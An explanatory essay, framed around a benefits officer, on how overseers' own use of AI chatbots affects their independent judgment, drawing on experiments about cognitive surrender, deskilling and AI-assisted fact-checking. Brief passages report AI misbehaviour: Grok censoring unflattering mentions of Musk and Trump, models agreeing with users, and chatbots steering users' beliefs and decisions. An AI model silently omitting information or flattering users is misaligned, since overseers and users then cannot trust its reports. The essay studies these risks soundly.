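# Whether human oversight survives when human thinking runs partly on AI services

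## What oversight asks of a person, and how an AI service enters that person's thinking

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person watches an AI system, judges its outputs, and stops or corrects it when needed. Laws and ethics guidelines treat it as a main safeguard where a system's mistakes could deprive someone of income, health or liberty. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The safeguard depends on the overseer's independent judgment, meaning the ability to reach and act on a conclusion that differs from the AI's. But overseers can now do some of their thinking with AI services such as ChatGPT, and the company that runs such a service (the provider) can change, restrict or withdraw it. Philosophers, lawyers and some legislatures have proposed rights over one's own mind, but it is unclear whether those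 rights, or existing laws, protect the kind of judgment that oversight needs.

Suppose an AI system at a public agency reads each benefits claim and recommends approval or rejection, and a benefits officer must accept or overrule every recommendation. The files and the queue are long, so she asks a separate chatbot to summarise each file, weigh the arguments and draft the reasons for the decision letter. One day the AI system recommends stopping a man's payments because he missed an appointment. A hospital letter on page 40 of his file shows that he was in surgery that day.

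The officer now works with two AI systems, but her employer has asked her to watch only one. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate the work an AI system does or assists (the "task layer") from the people, rules and tools that oversee it (the "oversight layer"). They argue that oversight has to be deliberate, with named people in named roles, and that organisations should write down how each oversight tool can fail. In their scheme, the recommending system belongs to the task layer and the chatbot is an oversight tool. Nobody has written down anything about the chatbot, because the officer started using it on her own initiative.

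### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

An overseer needs causal power, meaning that she can change the system or its effects. A "pseudo-option", such as a broken stop button or an objection to an office that ignores her objections by default, does not count. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see that a risk exists and which action would avert it. She needs self-control, which is the ability to decide on any of the available actions and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the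 risk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who lacks them, a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

All of this comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make a person morally responsible, so an officer who lacks one of them is less able to prevent harm and less fairly blamed for it. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. People in this position seem to sense their lack of control. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash.

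The officer's chatbot leaves her causal power almost untouched, because she can still press "reject" and the rejection still holds. But it can reduce her epistemic access. If the summary omits the hospital letter, she can overrule the recommendation but has no reason to. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for signals, in which the overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The letter is available to the officer, but whether she notices it depends on the summary, and the chatbot's weighing of the arguments affects how she interprets it.

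Self-control is harder to classify. A system's output acts as an anchor. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a defendant's high risk score, becomes more likely to find the risk high, and pays more attention to information that fits the score. The recommendation already anchors the officer, and a chatbot that has read it may well add a second anchor. If nothing goes wrong for a while, she may also develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness", which Sterz and colleagues think could be classed as a failure of self-control or of intentions. As a partial remedy, they mention making people think about the case before they see the output, though users like such systems less.

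The chatbot could even help with the overseer's intentions. An overseer who must justify every override in writing may let a bad output stand because she cannot think of a good explanation, and a chatbot drafts reasons for overruling as quickly as reasons for agreeing.

### Cognitive offloading and its degrees

Psychologists call handing part of a mental task to something outside the head "cognitive offloading". *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as physical action that changes a task's information-processing requirements "so as to reduce cognitive demand". Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. With a chatbot, it helps to distinguish three degrees of offloading, according to what the officer hands over.

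The officer can look something up, such as what the rules accept as a good reason for missing an appointment. People have long done this with books and search engines, and the evidence that it harms them is weaker than commonly believed. A well-known 2011 finding was that people remember less of what they expect to be able to find again, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate. The chatbot's answer may be wrong, but the officer can check it against the rulebook.

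She can ask for an argument, such as the best case against stopping the payments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts older tools, which took over storage and calculation but left people to compose the thought, with generative AI, which can compose it too. Whether that weakens judgment depends on the request. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes a student who asks for a counterexample, and so keeps control of the standards of judgment, from one who asks for a solution before making sense of the problem. An officer who asks "what would the claimant's lawyer point to?" is in the better position, and might find page 40 sooner than she would have alone.

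Or she can adopt the AI's verdict by asking whether to reject, reading the answer and pasting it into the letter. The researchers Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes as taking an AI's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny. A student with a calculator still decides which sum to do, but someone who surrenders gives up that part of the thinking too.

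The line between looking something up and delegating judgment is blurry. Asking an AI to summarize two hundred pages feels like looking something up, but choosing which pages matter is already a good part of the judgment. Counting how often someone uses AI doesn't show how much of their thinking they delegate. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes two hypothetical people who each call on an AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to generate the core argument.

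The officer also cannot easily tell whether the AI is supporting their thinking or replacing it. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 589 university students and early-career workers in three waves. It distinguished "dependent" offloading, where the AI does the core thinking, from "autonomous" offloading, where the person uses the AI's output to inform their own thinking. People who reported more dependent offloading also reported ceding more control of their thinking and feeling less intrinsic motivation, and both were associated with lower ratings of their own independent judgment. These are correlations between self-ratings, so they cannot show that offloading caused the lower ratings or that anyone's judgment was actually worse. But the two kinds of offloading brought similar immediate benefits, which suggests that a person's satisfaction with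 the tool is a poor guide to whether the AI is doing their core thinking.

### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means following an AI's output when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. People also call it automation bias, though some researchers use that term only for the mental habit behind the behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly wider definition, which also covers delegating a decision that the person should not have delegated. The paper stresses that over-reliance is something a person does, and so differs from trust, which is a state of mind. The officer may thoroughly distrust her chatbot and still paste in its verdict because forty claims are waiting.

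Ibrahim and colleagues trace the behaviour to features of the model, the product and the user. Language models produce fluent, confident prose whether or not the content is true, and they tend to agree with the user. Interfaces seldom show how uncertain an answer is. People have limited time and attention. An officer who once caught the chatbot in an error may also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice.

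Over-reliance and lost independent judgment overlap, but they are different. Suppose the recommendation to stop the payments had been correct and the officer had approved it without reading it. A test that counts errors would record no over-reliance, yet she would have exercised no judgment. The difference matters more as AI systems get better, because then most unread approvals turn out fine. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, since it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere. In benefits work, some decisions also involve discretion and have no agreed right answer to score against.

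The habit, repeated over many files, may also wear down the skill. Ibrahim and colleagues call this long-run pattern overdependence and distinguish it from a single error. In one of the few measurements from professional practice, clinicians' tumour detection rate in colonoscopies was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* (2026). Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that extended AI use degrades the capacities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws together work on automation from several fields, and it is more persuasive about the direction of the effect than about its size in any particular job.

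### What the provider controls

The description so far would also fit a fixed tool such as a reference book, but the chatbot is a service that its provider still controls after the officer starts using it.

| What the provider controls | What it settles for the officer | What she can see of it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | What the model has learned and which kinds of answer it favours | Very little |
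| Hidden instructions | Tone, topics and priorities, through text that the model receives before her question | Nothing, unless the provider publishes the text |
| Stored memory | What carries over from her earlier conversations | In some products a list of saved notes, but not how a note changed an answer |
| Refusals | Which requests get no answer, or a thinner one | An outright refusal, but seldom an omission |
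| Price | How much use, speed and capability her agency gets | The price list |
| Updates | Which version of the model answers her today | At most a version name or a notice |
| Withdrawal | Whether the service is there tomorrow | An announcement, if the provider makes one |

Price is the most visible of these. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists the September 2026 announcements by OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT. They include a $500 plan with 25 times the usage allowance of the ordinary Plus subscription, and a tier that runs the GPT-6 Astra model up to eight times faster for six times the standard price.

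Training is among the hardest parts of an AI service for an overseer to inspect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies usually limit what they disclose about their training data, partly for legitimate reasons such as security and intellectual property. This makes it hard for outside researchers to work out how the data shape a model's behaviour, and a benefits officer has no way to do so. The Schneier on Security essay *As the AI Arms Race Ramps up, We Can't Let Big Tech Control Access to Information* argues that whoever controls the training data and infrastructure also controls which answers surface and whose expertise looks authoritative.

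Omissions are hard to notice because nothing marks them. Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, recalls that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly censored unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. A user who asked an unrelated question at the time would have noticed nothing. Stored memory affects users differently, by making an assistant harder to leave. *The Memory Wars* (2025), a speculative paper, argues that an assistant's value grows with the depth of what it remembers about a person. An officer whose chatbot has stored a year of her habits and phrasing would have to start again if she switched to another.

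Memory also differs legally from the other items in the table, because it is the only one that by its nature consists of data about the officer. New training or a rewritten hidden instruction can affect her just as it affects every other user, even if the provider doesn't know her name. Data-protection law governs what companies collect or infer about a person, so it applies to the claimant's hospital letter once the officer pastes it into the chatbot, but much less to a change in how the chatbot summarises such letters.

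Such a change would reach many people at once. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. CTV News's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) put the number at 900 million in late February. Most of these people do not pay. When the total was still about 900 million, OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase AI* (2026) reported a little over 50 million subscribers and an advertising pilot earning at a rate of more than $100 million a year. Use at work is growing too. *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports 2.5 million business customers and 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex. None of these sources gives a separate count of people whose job is to check another AI system.

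The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes applications in healthcare, finance and education that rely on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. The agency's recommending system and the officer's chatbot may run on the same model, which she cannot see from her desk. If they do, the chatbot's second opinion may miss the same problems as the system's recommendation.

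Every case raises two questions. The first is whether the person lost independent judgment. To answer that in her case, we would need to know what she would have decided without the chatbot, and whether she could still have overruled the system if she had wanted to. The second is which right or law, proposed or already in force, would have applied. That depends on what the provider did, since a rule about stored memory may be useless against a hidden instruction.

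## Solving problems with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

We can't tell from a single decision what the benefits officer would have decided without her chatbot. An experiment can answer that question for a group by giving a chatbot to some people at random and comparing their answers with everyone else's. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three preregistered experiments, meaning that they recorded their predictions and planned analyses beforehand. Their pooled data cover 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, each of which is one person's attempt at one puzzle.

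### Puzzles that invite a wrong answer

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each item has an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles of this kind. Some participants had a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. They could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed in their own final answer. They did not know that an instruction made the chatbot give the correct answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation each time.

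In the first experiment, 359 people worked in private cubicles at a university laboratory, 121 without the chatbot and 238 with it. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles for which the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% of those for which it had a wrong one. Compared with the group without the chatbot, that is a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 14 (15 in the paper's abstract).

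Participants opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Many of those who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong answer was also the tempting one. The 14-point loss in accuracy understates the effect of consulting a wrong chatbot, because it is an average that includes puzzles where the chat stayed closed. If an unopened chat window made no difference, the whole loss comes from the 53% of trials in which people opened it. In those trials, people gave about 27 fewer correct answers per hundred than they would have given alone. That loss is over-reliance in the strict sense, and it is still large for a chatbot that people were free to ignore.

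Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those working alone, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. This added confidence may matter more to an overseer than the lost accuracy, because doubt would make the benefits officer open the file and read page 40. Participants who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, and those who did better on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

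A provider could do the same with its own hidden instructions, and like Shaw and Nave it would need no data about the user.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The second experiment is closer to the benefits officer's situation, because she has a queue and about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The others had no time limit. In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had been right. Everyone in these two experiments had the chatbot, except on one randomly placed puzzle that they had to solve alone.

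| Condition | Puzzle solved alone | Chatbot users, chatbot right | Chatbot users, chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

"Chatbot users" here are participants who opened the chat on at least two puzzles. They chose to open it, so they may differ from the whole group, whose results are in the first column.

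Time pressure lowered all three scores, but it did not make people follow the chatbot's wrong answers more often (72.3% of the time with time pressure, 74.6% without). When the chatbot was right, hurried people using it did far better than unhurried people working alone, so a manager with a backlog might want a chatbot.

Payment and feedback made people more discerning. They rejected 42.3% of wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without payment and feedback, and followed 92.2% of correct answers, compared with 87.6%. But when the chatbot was wrong, its users still solved only 40.6% of the puzzles, while people in the same condition solved 64.2% without it.

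The experiment always combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show which of them helped. If it was the feedback, most overseers will not see the same improvement, because they get little feedback on their decisions. A benefits officer may learn from an appeal months later that one of her decisions was wrong, but she never finds out about most of the others.

### What "cognitive surrender" means

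Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender". They build on psychology's common distinction between fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), adding AI as a "System 3" outside the brain. People who surrender stop deliberating, whereas those who offload keep deliberating as they use the AI's output. Nave adds, in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), that people who surrender do not notice that the AI made the decision. In the same piece, Shaw contrasts chatbots with human experts, who hedge and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts listeners to weigh their advice.

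However, the experiments recorded answers, and surrender and offloading can lead to the same answer. In the pooled analysis, Shaw and Nave looked at trials where someone consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. They counted a trial as surrender if the person followed the chatbot, and as offloading if the person rejected its answer and solved the puzzle. Surrender made up 73.2% of these trials and offloading 19.7%. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

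The rule is crude because it counts people as having surrendered even if they worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, or had already made the same mistake and wanted confirmation. So the 73.2% is good evidence of how often people ended up with the chatbot's error, but weaker evidence of how little they thought. The third experiment gives some support to the paper's interpretation. Participants who were paid and given feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers, so some of the others could presumably have rejected more too, although the feedback also taught people that the chatbot was unreliable.

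### When deferring is rational, and when it stops being oversight

Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Their results support this more strongly than they acknowledge. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for those without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. It still raised scores slightly because participants were not very good at the puzzles on their own.

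The case for deferring grows with the quality of the system, and some simple arithmetic shows how fast. Take decisions with only two possible outcomes, such as continuing or stopping a payment. Overruling a wrong recommendation then fixes it, and overruling a correct one spoils it. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are correct, *w* the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer overrules, and *c* the share of correct ones that she overrules. Her interventions change the share of correct decisions by

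(1 − *a*) × *w* − *a* × *c*

This is above zero only if *w*/*c* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). Participants in the first experiment rejected 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of correct ones, a ratio of about 2.8. An overseer with the same rates would improve on a system only if it was right less than about 73% of the time. With the rates that payment and feedback produced (42.3% and 7.8%), the limit rises to about 84%. To improve on a system that is right 95% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a correct one. These figures are only illustrations, since real overseers would presumably adjust their rates to the system. But an overseer who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones lowers accuracy by intervening.

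Some errors are worse than others, but the formula counts them all equally. Wrongly stopping a sick man's income may do more harm than continuing several payments that should have ended, so an overseer who catches a few wrongful stops can be worth having even if she lowers the overall score.

An overseer who always defers also leaves the agency exactly as accurate as it would have been without her. Deference stops being oversight when she is as likely to overrule a correct recommendation as a wrong one (*w* = *c*), even if she is making the best decisions she can.

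The benefits officer doesn't have to think hard about every case. A doctor who questions a reliable laboratory machine's results only when they don't fit the patient defers to it almost all the time, but can still catch some errors. The officer could reasonably rely on her chatbot's summaries of routine files if she had checked a sample of them against the full files, and kept reading the full file in the kinds of case where the sample had shown omissions. Her deference would then rest on her own judgment of the tool. Shaw and Nave's participants had no comparable grounds for trusting the chatbot, because they knew nothing about its record on these puzzles when they began.

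### Giving up "I don't know"

Besides approving or overruling a recommendation, an overseer can say that she doesn't know yet, and ask for another document or refer the case to someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a paper from July 2026, tested whether access to AI affects this option. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, people answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline, by writing "I don't know" or leaving the answer blank. The researchers picked details that online texts seldom mention, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. (Stronger models got several of the questions right.)

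In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a replication that used pre-recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

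| Experiment | Declined without AI, no money / money at stake | Declined with AI, no money / money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Optional advice, rule stated once | 17% / 21% | 1% / 2% |
| Optional advice, reminder at every question | 32% / 41% | 2% / 8% |
| Advice shown automatically | 35% / 39% | 1% / 7% |

In the experiment where participants saw the payment rule only once, those playing for money would have lost about 8 cents each over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it, going by the average rates. In the same experiment, when no money was at stake, confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when people had access to AI. The researchers had expected AI to weaken the effect of the money but found no sign of that. When people had AI, playing for money led them to consult it less and answer more accurately, but it restored only a little of their willingness to decline.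 The experiment with automatic advice is the closest to the benefits officer's position, because the recommendation is on her screen before she has formed a view.

With no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. If they had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, this share would not have fallen, so some of them must have given wrong answers to questions they would have got right without it.

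Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to the chatbot cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. This is only partly convincing, since people had no way of knowing that deferring would lead them to miss correct answers, and someone whose chatbot is usually right might reasonably expect it to know the colour of a football kit. The experiments show that people are less likely to say "I don't know" when they are given a ready answer, but not how they behave once they know how unreliable its source is. The researchers also note that they did not test advice that is usually right, which is probably what the benefits officer gets.

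### Conversations outside the laboratory

Laboratory participants have little reason to care about a puzzle or a film. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to see how people use a chatbot in their own lives. The research came from Anthropic, which provides Claude. An outside team could not have obtained the data, but Anthropic has an interest in the results.

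AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales: whether the conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, whether the user was handing over value judgments, and whether they were handing over decisions or actions that depend on their values. In a validation test, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

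Anthropic's summary puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 on each scale. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe on at least one scale, compared with under 1% of those about software. A chart in the summary shows about 3% for legal and government matters, the category nearest to the benefits officer's work.

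Most of these users asked for what they got, such as a verdict on who was right in a quarrel or the exact words to send to a partner, and many seem to have sent those words unchanged. Some later returned and expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. Ratings fell below average where people appeared to have acted against their own values, but stayed high where they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. So user ratings are an unreliable way to detect harm. Users' willingness also complicates any right against interference with the mind, because the provider can reply that the user invited it.

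The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that year, but the researchers could not tell from the data whether this was because the models changed, users' habits changed or different people left ratings.

Sharma and colleagues saw one conversation at a time and could not know what a user would have decided alone, so they speak of the "potential" for disempowerment. They found signs of actual disempowerment involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and involving actions in 0.018%. Those are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice seldom return to tell the chatbot.

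They also do not treat deference or the loss of a skill as harmful in itself. Their definition counts a lost skill only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so someone who has GPS is no worse off for no longer being able to navigate by the stars. An overseer does need the skill she risks losing, because her job is to spot bad outputs.

People can sometimes describe this loss themselves if researchers let them answer in their own words. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 software engineering students through a semester-long team project. Some relied on AI until they had a program they could not understand, and then had to rely on AI even more. Students described this in focus groups and open-ended written answers, but the surveys' multiple-choice questions did not detect it. An employer who monitors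 overseers with a multiple-choice survey might miss it too.

Some students recovered their judgment after the teachers relaxed deadlines and gave a lecture and a lab session on working with AI. These students had the AI work in small steps they could test, and asked it to explain its code. The study covered only one course and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how common either outcome is.

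### Whether the skill survives

The best-known evidence on lasting effects is the fall in colonoscopy detection rates mentioned earlier. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI detection in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on, and the researchers compared only examinations done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

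Each of the 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had practiced for nearly 28 years on average, so they are unlikely to have lost the skill itself in three months. They may instead have searched less attentively on days when the AI was off, which would be no better for patients.

Something other than the AI may also have caused the fall in the detection rate. The researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for both. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists other possible explanations, including seasonal variation and general trends over time. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

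A newer trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after the clinics removed it. None of these differences was statistically significant. The margin of error allows for a modest decline, but not one as large as the Polish estimate.

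The two results may be compatible. The Norwegian measure leaves out small adenomas, which are the easiest to miss. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used the AI. Once it was gone, they did no better than before, after adjustment for differences between patients. The researchers had expected the improvement to last. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports that maths learners retained less knowledge when they used generative AI, but it reports no such decline with calculators or search engines. A new benefits officer who has used the chatbot from her first day may be more at risk of never learning to spot a bad recommendation than of losing that ability. Neither colonoscopy study could test this, because neither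 had a comparison group of doctors who trained over the same period without AI.

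## Fact-checkers who check an AI with an AI's help

The puzzle-solvers and doctors used AI for their own tasks, whereas the benefits officer uses it to judge another AI's work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a study of a similar arrangement. Raters judged whether sentences from Gemini, Google's AI model, were true, and some had help from an AI fact-checker.

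The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence, and their majority vote set the correct label. The raters were online workers recruited through Prolific, whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted evidence word for word, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, threw out badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

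### Sending people the doubtful cases

Raters working alone judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and the AI judged 87.7% correctly. The AI was less accurate when it was less confident. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' answers for these 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

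The overall score doesn't show how many errors this arrangement keeps from human review. The AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125 or so were in high-confidence answers that no person would check, so even flawless raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the officer's agency sent her only the doubtful claims, and stopping payments to the man who had been in surgery was a high-confidence decision, she would never open his file.

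### Ten ways of helping a rater

The researchers then asked whether the AI could help people judge the 280 doubtful sentences, even though it was worse at this than they were. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people each and varied what each group saw.

One group had no assistance. Another saw the AI's search queries and results, and a third saw those plus the quotes it had selected as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of its reasoning (together with the evidence), its verdict and its confidence. The last group saw a "debate" of two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

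| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

These scores are for individual raters and tend to be lower than majority-vote scores. The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other two figures in its row.

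Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters do much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the overall score alone would make the tool look harmless. Raters also did worse on the AI's errors when they saw its verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning. With the verdict alone, the drop fell just short of statistical significance. Under the EU's AI Act, overseers are expected to stay alert to automation bias, but these raters over-relied on the AI despite several warnings that its output could mislead them.

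Search results with quoted evidence were the only display that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because the rater still had to reach a verdict. Jain and colleagues add that the evidence may have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. For the benefits officer, the equivalent would be a chatbot that quotes the relevant passages with their page numbers and recommends nothing. She would then weigh the evidence herself, though she would not see page 40 if the chatbot's search missed it.

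A provider could switch every user from the helpful display to the harmful one without collecting any new data.

The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on the AI. Shaw and Nave's paid puzzle-solvers did improve, but they also received feedback, which may have mattered more than the money.

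Raters also spent longer on each sentence with any kind of assistance than with none, and the search results and evidence were among the slowest kinds to use. An officer with forty claims waiting may prefer the verdict for that reason alone.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used the same approach and found a similar problem on other tasks. It reports results for 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, where a person's own judgment was most needed. The AI had got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its outputs directly adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

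### What practice changed

The study got its best result by giving raters assistance with the doubtful sentences and letting the AI decide the rest. In a further round, 264 raters used the search results and evidence, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no assistance.

Some of those two extra points may have come from practice rather than the evidence. The 89.3% used ratings from the first round, when the task was new to people, whereas the researchers opened the later round to everyone who had taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their final round suggests that practice contributed a lot. By then, unassisted raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority vote with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%, and adding the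 evidence display raised that only to 90.5%.

The most leading display made these practised raters less accurate on the doubtful sentences. They were right 74.1% of the time without assistance and 70.0% of the time when they saw the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together. They were now more skilled, so they had more to lose by deferring to the AI. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) found a similar pattern with mammograms in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They reanalysed data from 50 professionals who each read 180 mammograms with and without a computer aid. The aid helped weaker readers and hindered stronger ones.

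An agency that tests a tool on new recruits may therefore learn little about its effect on experienced staff. To tell whether the tool still helps as the recruits improve, the agency would have to repeat the test and include a group that works without the tool.

### The arithmetic of uncaught errors

Gemini models both wrote the sentences in this study and fact-checked them. The researchers did not test an unrelated fact-checker, so their results cannot show how many of the AI's confident errors a different model would have caught.

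Let *e* be the chance that an AI system gets a particular item wrong, and *m* the chance that the reviewer misses the error if there is one. Both vary from item to item. The share of all items that end up with an uncaught error is

E[*e*] × E[*m*] + Cov(*e*, *m*)

E is the average over all items, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when *e* and *m* tend to be high on the same items. When the system and the reviewer do badly on the same cases, multiplying the two average rates underestimates the errors that get through, because it leaves out the covariance.

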